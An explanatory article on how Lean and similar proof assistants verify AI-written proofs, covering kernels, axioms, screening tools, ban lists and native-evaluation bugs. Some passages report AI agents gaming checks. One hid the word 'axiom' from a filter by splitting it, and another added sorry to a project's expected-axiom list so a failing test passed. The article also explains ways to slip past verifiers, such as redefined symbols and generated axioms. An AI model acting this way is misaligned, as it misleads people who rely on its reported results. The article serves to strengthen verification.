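# Checking AI-Generated Proofs with a Formal Verifier

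## How does a proof assistant check a proof written by an AI?

A proof assistant, also called a formal verifier, is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. People or AI systems write the proofs, and the program checks them mechanically against the rules of a logic. A formal proof includes every step down to the axioms, even those that an ordinary mathematical paper leaves for an expert to fill in. As Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), a formal proof has so many steps that a computer generally has to check it.

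Proof assistants in use include HOL Light, Isabelle, Metamath, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. It also dominates AI work. SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the computing society ACM, calls it the "de facto choice" for AI systems that reason about mathematics, as quoted in slides by Lean (2026). Part of its appeal is Mathlib, its main mathematical library, which human experts review. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib's 2.5 million lines of code, which come from more than 700 contributors. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

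People used to write formal proofs slowly by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years and had about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. A proof that long is too long for people to referee by reading, so confidence in it has to come from how the machine checks it.

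### From source text to stored theorem

A very small theorem is enough to show the whole route. This one comes from the *Tactics* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, an introductory textbook:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p
```

`Prop` stands for "proposition" and `∧` for "and". The line introduces two propositions, `p` and `q`, along with a proof of `p` named `hp` and a proof of `q` named `hq`. The part after the last colon is the claim that `p` and `q` and `p` all hold.

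Lean uses one language for statements and proofs, as the textbook explains in its chapter *Propositions and Proofs*. A proposition is a type, like the type of natural numbers in a programming language, and a proof of it is a value of that type, just as 7 is a value of the type of natural numbers. Proving a theorem therefore means constructing a value of the right type, and Lean checks the proof by checking that the value has that type.

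Lean processes a file one command at a time, in stages that *The Lean Language Reference* describes in *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands shorthand, fills in what the author left implicit and translates the result into a much simpler core language. For the theorem above, it first translates the statement into a type, and the goal is to construct a value of that type. The author can write that value out directly, but most authors use tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal and help construct the proof. The textbook's script has five tactics.

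| Tactic | Goals left afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| `apply And.intro` | `p`, and `q ∧ p` |
| `exact hp` | `q ∧ p` |
| `apply And.intro` | `q`, and `p` |
| `exact hq` | `p` |
| `exact hp` | none |

The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B, so applying it splits the goal A ∧ B into two goals, A and B. The `exact` tactic closes a goal by supplying a complete proof of it.

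Together, the tactics build a proof term, the complete and explicit proof object. Lean prints it as `fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩`. This function takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a pair containing the proof of `p` and a second pair that holds the proofs of `q` and `p`. The textbook also has a two-line script for the same theorem, which produces the same term.

The term now goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proof terms against the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, lists the steps. The kernel first checks that the theorem's name is not already in use, that the declared type is a type, and that it contains no stray variables. Then it works out the proof term's type and compares it with the declared type. The two must be equal by definition, meaning that unfolding definitions and computing shows them to be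 the same, as with 2 + 3 and 5. In the example, the term's type is "for all propositions `p` and `q`, if `p` and if `q`, then `p ∧ q ∧ p`", which is the theorem's statement.

The kernel can stay small because the elaborator does the laborious tasks first, such as inferring omitted arguments. The elaborator also rewrites recursive functions into a primitive form that always terminates, so the kernel needs no termination checker.

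If the types agree, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, a table of declarations (named definitions, theorems and axioms). At the end of the source file, Lean writes the new declarations to a compiled `.olean` file, and any file that imports the source file loads them from there.

The statement of a theorem can compile in Lean even if it is false. It can be written as a definition, which compiles as long as it is well formed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" as the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This definition looks right and compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An attempted proof of it would not compile. Mathematicians often use "theorem" for both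 the statement and its proof, so someone who hears that "the theorem compiles in Lean" should find out whether the file contains a proof or only the statement.

### Trusted and untrusted parts

The five tactics above do very little. Others run long automated searches, and an AI may have written the script, the tactics, or both. None of that code has to be correct, because the kernel checks the proof term it produces. Suppose a faulty tactic had produced the term `⟨hp, ⟨hp, hp⟩⟩`. That term proves `p ∧ p ∧ p`, but the theorem is `p ∧ q ∧ p`, so the kernel would reject it. The check is the same whether the term came from a careful mathematician or from a language model guessing. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that Lean is a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics because a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms.

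Because Lean keeps the proof term, other people can check it with other software. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that someone who absolutely distrusts the proof can write their own checker, and then needs to trust only that checker and the logic. Lean's own kernel is a C++ program. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented a second kernel, written in Lean, which can recheck all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels, one of which checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

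All this depends on the kernel being correct, and kernels can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs discovered that year in Lean's kernel and other checkers.

In an ordinary run, the kernel works inside a much larger program, so a user who relies on that run also trusts the parser, the elaborator and everything else around the kernel. For users who don't want to trust all of that, *Type Checking in Lean 4* recommends using an export, a plain data file of declarations and proof terms that a checker can read without running the author's code.

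Metaprograms make this a practical worry. A metaprogram is code that runs during compilation and can create or change declarations. Every tactic is one, and any Lean file can add new tactics, notation and commands. Commands can run arbitrary code on the machine. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he sandboxed the code before trying to compile it, because in theory it could have deleted all his files.

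Metaprograms can also affect the statement being proved. The kernel receives only the core-language version of a theorem. If a file redefines a familiar symbol, a line that looks like a famous conjecture may translate into an easy statement, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of that statement.

### Systems that do not keep the proof

HOL Light and Isabelle use another method to guard against bad tactics. Both go back to Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and his assistants built in the 1970s. Milner's previous system had stored its proofs, which kept filling the memory of a computer that could address little more than a megabyte. Edinburgh LCF therefore carried out each step of a proof without recording it and kept only the resulting theorem. Paulson quotes a comparison with a lecturer who erases the early parts of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for the later ones.

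The safety of this design depends on controlling how a program can create a theorem. HOL Light represents a theorem as a value of a special type in the programming language OCaml, as Harrison explains in *HOL Light*. OCaml's type checker lets a program create such a value only by applying one of ten primitive rules of inference or by making a definition. The system also assumes three mathematical axioms. The ten rules are all about as simple as the one that takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u.

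Users can write elaborate proof procedures, but a procedure can only call the primitive rules in some order. Harrison's procedure for real arithmetic is several dozen pages of code. A bug in it would produce an error message or, in an unusual case, a true theorem different from the one the user wanted. In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel describe the same foundation for Isabelle. Its kernel uses abstract types to ensure soundness and doesn't need to store proofs.

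So an AI writing for HOL Light has no easier way past the kernel than one writing for Lean, but the two systems differ in what an outsider can check. A Lean user can hand over a proof term, whereas an LCF-style system, Paulson notes, produces no certificate. A sceptic has to trust its kernel and, in HOL Light's case, OCaml's type checker as well.

Lean's proof certificates are large. Paulson, writing on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, observed that proofs had grown as fast as computers. AI has made the problem more pressing. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of over a billion lines, which are too large for the current method of rechecking proofs with external kernels.

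### Axioms, placeholders and builds

Most proofs rely on earlier theorems, which rely on still earlier ones, down to axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, as in arithmetic modulo 12, where 1 and 13 become the same number. Any file can declare further axioms, and a theorem that uses one is only as reliable as that axiom.

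Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean then treats the goal as proved, whatever it is, warns that the declaration uses `sorry`, and records the gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`. This is useful for outlining a long proof and filling in the pieces in any order, but it also means that a theorem with a complete proof of its own can depend on an unproved lemma. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in *The Lean Language Reference*, the editor still shows blue check marks beside such a theorem. The gap appears in the axiom report, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other results.

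A build compiles all files of a project and reports errors and warnings. If the file containing a theorem builds without either, the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in that file and its imports. The imports therefore need as much attention as the file. Whoever receives a proof can require it to rely only on an approved library, meaning a specified set of files or results. Mathlib is the natural choice because people review it. A library's size is no substitute for this review. Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, was already longer than Mathlib by October 2026, at more than 3 million lines.

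### The generate-and-check loop

Lean checks an AI system's proofs and also provides feedback for correcting them. When a language model writes a proof, Lean compiles it and either accepts it or produces a list of errors and unfinished goals, which go back to the model for another attempt. If a model had written `exact hq` as the second line of the example, Lean would have reported that `hq` proves `q` where the goal was `p`, and the model could have repaired that one line.

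Lean's feedback is more detailed than a pass or a fail, because during elaboration it records the state of the proof at each tactic, along with any error message. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats every tactic without an error as a verified step, even when the proof as a whole fails. Such a step is sound but may not bring the proof closer to completion. Developers also use Lean's verdicts as the reward signal for reinforcement learning, as *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes.

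Long proofs need many attempts, and designers have to decide what a model should carry over from one to the next. The prover in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) has no access to its own history. Instead, a separate language model call turns the reasoning, code and feedback from the last attempt into notes for the next one, with instructions to keep to the facts and suggest no strategy. In *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the model gets a summary of the previous round and its own working file. It also gets the original problem file, which never changes, and an instruction to restore the original statement if the one in the working file no longer matches.

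That instruction addresses a weakness of the loop. Lean checks whatever statement is in the file, so a model that adds a hypothesis can get a clean build for an easier theorem. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) adds a separate check against this. The system starts from a file with `sorry` in place of the proofs and replaces the placeholders one by one. Each clean build then goes to a fresh agent, whose only task is to decide whether the file still proves the original statement. That agent is also a language model, so its judgment is less reliable than a kernel check.

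*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) traces the loop's progress from competition problems to open research problems. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. The loop has also produced Lean solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Mathematicians now use it on their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that more than a dozen people in his research community have done so, and that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that the AI had formalized his papers correctly.

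### Validity, dependence and meaning

An accepted file raises three separate questions. Is the proof valid, meaning that a correct kernel accepts the term as a proof of the declared statement? Which axioms and imported results does the proof depend on? Does the statement mean what the mathematician intended?

A proof can pass the kernel's check without establishing the intended theorem. Somebody could declare the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept the line, but the result would be worthless because it depends on a false axiom. An AI could also take the correct statement, with a, b and c positive, and prove it only for n = 3, using Mathlib and the three standard axioms. That proof would be valid and use no doubtful axioms, but it would establish only the case usually credited to Euler, while Fermat's claim covers every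 n above 2.

Software can do most of the checking of whether a proof is valid and what it depends on. But *The Lean Language Reference* says that Lean can establish only that a statement has a proof, not that it is the statement somebody intended. The reference also distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which deliberately mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For any proof that might be malicious, it recommends using Comparator, a tool that checks the proof against a trusted copy of the statement, rather than relying on a build alone.

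## How are candidate tactics and drafts screened before the full check?

An AI prover usually makes many failed attempts for each success, and a full check of a single attempt can take minutes. Most systems therefore run quick tests first and send only the attempts that pass to the full check, which compiles the file in a clean environment, compares its theorem with the required one, and examines the axioms the proof depends on.

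SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* uses a typical sequence of tests. Contestants' programs decide whether one algebraic equation implies another and must support each answer with a Lean proof. An automatic judge returns "unparsed" if it cannot read the answer's data format, "malformed" if the answer breaks the required layout, "incomplete_proof" if the proof uses a placeholder or a banned axiom, and "incorrect" if Lean rejects the proof. It accepts all other answers.

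### Testing a single tactic

The textbook theorem from the previous section starts with the goal `p ∧ q ∧ p`, where `hp` proves `p` and `hq` proves `q`. Suppose a model proposes six candidates for the first tactic.

| Candidate | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| `apply (And.intro` | The parser stops at the missing bracket. |
| `exact hr` | It parses, but nothing has the name `hr`. |
| `exact hp` | It fails, because `hp` proves only `p`. |
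| `skip` | It succeeds and leaves the goal as it was. |
| `apply And.intro` | It leaves two goals, `p` and `q ∧ p`. |
| `constructor` | It leaves the same two goals. |

The prover keeps `apply And.intro` and drops the rest. `constructor` is also valid, but it produces the same two goals, so keeping it would only repeat work.

Missing names are common because Mathlib keeps changing and models use names from older versions. Del Tredici, McCarran and colleagues (2025), in *Ax-Prover*, found DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, released in April 2025, using a lemma name that Mathlib had deprecated eight weeks earlier. A wrong import is worse, since Lean then stops before it reaches the proof. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, found that 42.2% of the failed compilations of AxProverBase, the prover in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, stopped at an invalid import. Their own prover,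 h1, starts from a file that imports all of Mathlib and undoes any edit that breaks the imports.

Some tactics run for a long time, so provers set a limit. The SAIR judge allows Lean 300 seconds per proof. By default, h1 allows 600 seconds for a separate snippet of code and 1,200 for the working file. If Lean runs out of time on an edit, h1 restarts it and restores the previous version of the file. A timeout doesn't show that a proof is wrong, and time limits can make a prover miss real results. All sixteen of h1's attempts at the open Erdős problem 125 ended in Lean timeouts, although Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved it.

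A tactic can also succeed without making progress. Rewriting with the commutativity of addition turns `a + b = c` into `b + a = c`, and repeating the rewrite restores the original. A prover that keeps no record of earlier goals could alternate between these two until it reaches its search limit. To avoid this, it can store each state it reaches (the remaining goals and the hypotheses available for them) and drop any tactic that leads to a stored state.

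How many repeats this catches depends on what counts as the same state. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark built from unfinished proofs in real Lean projects, treats two gaps as duplicates only if they have exactly the same formal goal. A looser comparison catches more, such as one that ignores the names of bound variables. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service of the same name whose tool for merging Lean files compares statements this way. The tool can also unfold definitions before comparing statements, which takes more computation.

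These tests of single tactics were central to early AI provers. Vamshi and Yang (2026) recount some of that history in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. GPT-f (2020) showed that a language model could suggest useful proof steps. HyperTree Proof Search (2022) arranged the steps in a tree and used a learned estimate of each branch's value to choose where to search next. LeanDojo (2023) made it convenient for programs to read a proof state, run a tactic and look up relevant theorems in Mathlib. Many recent provers write whole drafts instead, though some still try out single steps. For example, Ax-Prover's toolkit includes a command for trying several proof attempts.

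### Running many checks at once

Loading Mathlib takes longer than checking a typical short proof. A Lean server avoids most of this delay by keeping the library loaded between requests. Kimina Lean Server, for example, keeps a pool of Lean processes running to check many proofs in parallel.

Xin and colleagues timed three ways of checking 5,000 proofs of competition problems on a machine with eight processor cores. Starting a new Lean process for each proof took a median of 5.14 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds for Kimina Lean Server and 1.05 for AXLE. The three methods agreed on every proof, with 4,708 passing, 287 failing and 5 running out of time. Parallel requests helped only until every core was busy. AXLE checked 0.29 proofs per second one at a time and 2.09 with eight in parallel. With sixteen in parallel, the rate stayed at 2.09 and the median time per proof rose to 4.68 seconds.

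AXLE is slightly slower than Kimina Lean Server because it runs every request in its own sandboxed process. In a shared process, definitions from one draft could affect the next, and a crash could make other requests fail. Isolation is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where thousands of drafts arrive together and the model is rewarded incorrectly if a verdict is wrong.

### Placeholders in drafts

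Ax-Prover uses the placeholder `sorry` to test the plan of a proof before working out the details. It outlines the proof in ordinary language, turns each step into a Lean statement with `sorry` as its proof, and then replaces the placeholders one at a time. After each step, a Lean tool returns 0 if it finds no problem, 1 for an error and 2 for a draft that is valid but incomplete or has warnings. A separate verifier accepts the final file only if it has no errors and contains neither `sorry` nor `admit`, a tactic with the same effect. Del Tredici and colleagues added the verifier partly because the prover sometimes stopped while errors remained.

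Placeholders also make it easier to divide the work. Xin and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that the greatest common divisor of 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 divides 2(m − n). A language model's first draft had a reasonable plan with two intermediate claims, but it didn't compile. AXLE turned each claim into a separate lemma with `sorry` as its proof. The model proved the first lemma, and an automatic repair tool proved the second with a single tactic. AXLE then put the pieces together. The process took two calls to the model, including the one for the failed draft.

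When a `sorry` stands for a number or a definition instead of a proof, any value of the right type will compile. *SorryDB* leaves out these gaps because software cannot check whether the value is the one the author wanted.

*BlueprintRepair* (2026), which repairs failed proof plans, lets a model postpone a proof in a draft with `sorry` but rejects `axiom`, `admit` and `native_decide`. Each `sorry` marks an unfinished step that the system can send to a prover. A new axiom would fill the same gap with an assumption and make the step look finished.

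To decide what to change in a failed draft, *Magenta* (2026) has a language model classify the failure as a mathematical error, where the argument is false or insufficient, or a coding error. Coding errors include bad syntax, missing lemmas, timeouts, forbidden words and altered theorems. Unclear cases also count as coding errors, which makes the system less likely to abandon a sound argument because of faulty Lean code.

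### Ban lists

A text search is the quickest way to find unfinished or suspicious proofs. The words to search for vary considerably across three lists from 2026. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in computational and applied mathematics, gives its list to the model as an instruction, while the SAIR judge enforces its list with software.

| Source | Forbidden words |
| --- | --- |
| *BlueprintRepair* | `axiom`, `admit`, `native_decide` |
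| *CAM-Bench* | `sorry`, `axiom`, `admit`, `unsafe`, `opaque`, `apply?`, `exact?`, `rw?`, `simp?`, `aesop?`, `solve_by_elim?`, `library_search` |
| SAIR Foundation | `sorry`, `admit`, `sorryAx`, `dbg_trace`, `dbgTrace`, `run_tac`, `mkSorry`, `initialize`, `builtin_initialize` |

Some of these words leave a gap or add an assumption. `native_decide` proves a statement by trusting the result of compiled code, so the kernel does not check the calculation. `run_tac` and `initialize` let the author run their own code. The commands ending in a question mark search for a proof step and print suggestions, which are useful while drafting but don't belong in a finished proof.

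A longer list of banned words does not make a benchmark secure. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, a thread on a Lean discussion forum, Hatfield (2026) described a test of AI systems on 297 conjectures that Google DeepMind's collection listed as unsolved. A proof had to compile with every warning treated as an error and contain none of 19 banned words, including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`. The benchmark also checked the axiom report. One proof passed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had found it in 178 seconds, and it seemed to settle a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green.

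Paul Lezeau replied that the statement, which the collection had wrongly labelled as open, was only a trivial upper bound already in the literature. No list of forbidden words could have caught that mistake. Adomas Baliuka added that people can write Lean code that would pass all of these tests and appear to prove a theorem without proving it. Hatfield agreed that the first version did not justify the name "zero-trust" and planned to add Comparator.

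#### Valid proofs that a text filter rejects

A simple text search would reject a valid proof because a comment contains "sorry for the long calculation". If it also matches parts of words, it would reject a lemma called `admits_basis` because the name contains `admit`. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) avoids the first problem by removing comments before its search. Matching only whole words solves the second, but a search for `sorry` then misses `sorryAx`, which needs its own entry, as in the SAIR list.

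The SAIR Foundation tests its filter on 24 cases of whole and partial words. It also keeps a set of valid proofs that earlier versions of the judge wrongly rejected, and reruns them after changes. Treating all warnings as errors can also wrongly reject valid proofs. A correct proof can fail because it uses a deprecated lemma name, even though Lean still allows the name and the kernel accepts the proof.

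#### Forbidden commands that a text filter misses

Lean files can create new commands while they compile, so a forbidden word does not have to appear in the source. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a harmless-looking command called `totally_safe_decl` expands into an axiom asserting a falsehood. A new tactic, `fake_simp`, then uses the axiom to prove that 1 = 2, and the file compiles. An author can also hide the word `axiom` from a text filter by joining "ax" and "iom" during the build, as an AI agent did in a submission to the benchmark FormalQualBench. The axiom report still lists the new axiom, because Lean generates the report from the stored declarations, not the source text.

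A filter can also miss a gap that nobody deliberately hid. Vamshi and Yang ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller DeepSeek model, on 659 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. With their search method and 128 attempts per problem, it appeared to solve 44. All 44 proofs compiled and passed a text search for `sorry`, but the axiom report showed that 19 depended on `sorryAx`, which left 25. When the model instead wrote 128 complete proofs per problem without the search method, the same check reduced the count from 18 to 10.

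The suspicious proofs used `apply?`, which had a known fault that Morrison (2025) had reduced to a few lines in Lean 4.9.0. When `apply?` was used in an attempted proof of a false statement, Lean gave no error message but never stored the theorem. Kimina Lean Server marked a published DeepSeek proof of this kind as incomplete (Rute, Baksys and Dos Santos, 2025). Vamshi and Yang used the same server with Lean 4.15.0, but their text search still let the 19 proofs through.

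Some projects therefore pair a text search with an axiom audit. The mathematical finance library searches its source files before the build, which then checks the axioms that 1,111 named results depend on. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a similar setup for a large project in quantum complexity theory, where the build stops if a theorem depends on an unexpected axiom. During a repair session, an AI agent added `sorry` to the list of expected axioms so that a failing test would pass. An audit found the change fourteen minutes later, before it reached the project's main version. This is a good reason to keep a screen's rules where the prover cannot edit them.

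### Keeping the statement fixed

AxProverBase has a language model compare the old and new files. The model checks whether the theorem statement is unchanged, whether the new proof contains `sorry` or `admit`, and whether anything else is wrong. Its instructions do not mention `native_decide`. Moalla and colleagues later removed 35 accepted proofs across nine runs for using `native_decide`, although those proofs may well be correct.

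It is safer not to let the model write the theorem statement. *CAM-Bench* has the model write only the proof and inserts it at a marked place in a fixed template. In the SAIR competition, the judge generates a separate file containing the required statement, named `Goal`, and the contestant supplies a term of that type. Both methods prevent a model from accidentally changing the theorem and take almost no compute. Comparing the text of two complete files protects less well, because a prover can leave the theorem's wording unchanged but redefine one of its symbols earlier in the file.

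### The acceptance rules of h1

The h1 prover applies looser rules to drafts than to finished proofs. Each time the model edits the file, h1 compiles it and reports any errors and the goal remaining at each `sorry`. The model may add its own lemmas and definitions, leave gaps, and use `native_decide` to test an idea. When the model submits the file, h1 first checks for errors and unfinished goals, and starts the full validation only if it finds none.

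For the full validation, h1 copies only the source file out of the model's workspace and compiles it again in a new sandbox with no network access. It ignores anything the model has already compiled. The original statement sits in storage that the model cannot reach. A tool called SafeVerify then compares the two compiled files and sends the new declarations through Lean's kernel again. To pass, a proof must meet these conditions:

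- It proves the original theorem, with the same name, type and definitions.
- It depends on no axioms except the three standard ones. This excludes `sorry`, new axioms and `native_decide`.
- SafeVerify finishes without an error or a timeout.

On problems where the answer is unknown, h1 also accepts a disproof, meaning a proof that the original statement is false. The same restrictions on axioms apply.

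Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with several language models. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench in a single run, and it solved the other two in further attempts after the benchmark's maintainers corrected some of its statements. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 90 of 100 advanced algebra problems in FATE-X and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also settled eight of 236 research problems listed as open, although two of those statements needed correction first.

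Quick feedback seems to account for part of this success. With the same model and a budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and AxProverBase solved 18. h1 makes small edits and compiles each one, whereas AxProverBase writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback. The two systems also differ in other ways. Without tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting goals and testing snippets, h1 solved 49.

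### How much time a screen saves

Suppose a prover makes N attempts. The screen takes s seconds per attempt, the full check takes c seconds, and a fraction f of the attempts pass the screen. Every attempt goes through the screen, but only fN reach the full check, so the total time is N(s + fc) seconds.

For 10,000 attempts, with s = 2, c = 60 and f = 5%, this comes to 10,000 × (2 + 0.05 × 60) = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. Running the full check on every attempt would take 600,000 seconds, or about a week. Screening saves time whenever s is less than (1 − f)c, which is 57 seconds in this example. With the same 2-second screen, it stops saving time once more than about 97% of attempts pass.

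A similar calculation gives the best order for several tests. If the tests reject attempts independently, the test with the lowest s/(1 − f), its average time per rejection, should go first. A text search that takes 0.01 seconds per draft and rejects 10% of drafts spends an average of 0.1 seconds per rejection. Compiling takes 5 seconds per draft and rejects 90%, which averages about 5.6 seconds per rejection, so the text search should come first even though it rejects far fewer drafts.

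On a real workload of 1,000 requests reported by Xin and colleagues, AXLE's faster checker, `verify_proof`, took 9,205 seconds in total, while Comparator took 151,267. The two agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished within ten minutes, and they accepted 58. Screening with `verify_proof` and sending only those 58 to Comparator would have taken about 18,000 seconds, roughly an eighth of the time needed to run Comparator on everything, assuming the 58 took Comparator's average time. `verify_proof` took less than a second on the median request but more than nine seconds on average, so a small number of slow drafts used most of the screening time.

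The formula leaves out the valid proofs that a screen rejects. For a hard theorem, the screen may reject the only correct proof among 10,000 attempts because of a word in a comment, and the prover would then have to start its search again. Letting a bad draft through does much less harm. In the example above, it takes another 60 seconds, provided that the full check still runs afterwards.

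## Why can a project build successfully without proving its theorem?

Lean completes a build as long as no file produces an error. An empty file passes, and so does a file that states a theorem but uses `sorry` in place of a proof. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a program that translates mathematical papers into Lean to find out whether their results are new. By default, the program rejects empty files, files that contain only imports, and any use of `sorry`. Porto warns that a file can pass these tests and still not express the paper's theorem.

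*ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, takes four criteria for a valid proof from Kevin Buzzard, and a clean build is only one of them. The statement must also match a trusted version, the theorem proved must be exactly the one intended, and the proof must pass a separate kernel check.

### What a clean build guarantees

A clean build, with no errors or warnings, means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem's statement. The blue double check marks in Lean's editor mean the same. *The Lean Language Reference* adds that the proof is of the statement as Lean translates it, using the notation and instances in the theorem's file and its imports. (An instance defines what an operation such as `+` means for a particular type.)

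This is enough for everyday work because it catches unfinished goals, a `sorry` in the theorem itself and accidental bugs in tactics. But the reader still has to trust that the statement means what it seems to mean, and that the people who wrote the imported files were honest, checked their own statements and used no unsound axioms.

How much checking a proof needs therefore depends on where it came from. The reference distinguishes between honest and malicious proofs. An honest attempt can contain mistakes, even in its tactics, but no code that serves only to get around the system, such as the option that turns off the kernel check. Unreviewed AI output counts as malicious, even if no deception was intended. A prover that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever builds may keep a file that doesn't prove the theorem, and nobody has read the file to catch this.

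The reference recommends four checks of increasing strength. Each one adds to the protection of those above it.

| Check | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Clean build | Catches errors in the proof, `sorry` in the theorem itself and accidental bugs in tactics |
| Axiom report | Catches `sorry` in earlier results, custom axioms and native evaluation |
| Replay | Catches stored declarations that the kernel never checked |
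| Comparator | Catches altered statements, malicious code and bugs that affect only some kernels |

### Missing proofs that cause only a warning

`sorry` causes a warning, not an error, so a script that checks only whether the build finished will accept an incomplete project. Reading the warnings helps, but Lean attaches each one to the declaration that contains the `sorry`, which may be a lemma in another file. In a large project, that warning can be easy to miss among hundreds about deprecated names.

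Running the axiom report on the main theorem reveals both `sorryAx` and any custom axioms. Unlike `sorry`, custom axioms don't cause a warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends banning them from a benchmark's problem files and everything those files import.

Isabelle makes it harder to overlook a missing proof. Its `sorry` command works only during interactive development, unless the user turns on the `quick_and_dirty` setting. According to its manual, Isabelle also marks any result obtained this way as depending on an oracle, its term for an outside source of unproved theorems. The `thm_oracles` command shows this mark.

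### Native evaluation

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation, such as checking a property for each of a million cases. Lean's kernel can do the calculation by unfolding definitions, but this is slow. Native evaluation, as in the tactic `native_decide`, is much faster because it runs compiled code. However, anyone who accepts the resulting proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

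They also have to trust parts of the libraries. Lean lets a library speed up a function by giving it a second definition that only compiled code uses. The kernel uses the original definition, and some kinds of replacement don't require a proof that the two agree. If the definitions give different answers for even one input, an author can prove one answer with the kernel and the other with native evaluation. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

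*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes such a case. The company was using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method when it found a bug in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returned the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while native evaluation proved that it contained text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor marked the proof with blue check marks.

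The kernel had correctly derived the theorem from a false assumption. The axiom report listed this assumption as a fourth axiom, with `native_decide` in its name, next to the three standard ones. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the fault was reported, and the disagreement itself five days after the report.

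Similar faults had occurred before. cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, reported one in a function that combines the elements of an array. When the function was used to add up 1, 2 and 3 with a stopping position past the end of the array, its logical definition gave 6 and its compiled version gave 0. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, argued that native evaluation meant trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". He considered the compiler axiom in the report useful for little except checking that a proof did not depend on it.

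Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, found a further weakness. One kind of replacement does require a proof that the two definitions agree, but that proof could rest on a false axiom. The axiom report for a theorem that used the replacement then listed only the general axiom for native evaluation, so a reader who trusted the compiler would have accepted the false axiom without seeing it.

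#### One axiom for each calculation

Until Lean 4.28, the proof term contained a request to run the calculation, and the kernel called the compiler to carry it out. All native proofs relied on the same general axioms, so the report looked the same whether a theorem used one native calculation or a hundred.

Lean 4.29 changed this, as *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) explained before the release. The tactic now runs the calculation itself, and the kernel no longer calls the compiler. If the answer is "true", the tactic adds an axiom stating that this particular calculation gives that answer. The axiom's name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and a user can click on the name to see where the tactic added the axiom.

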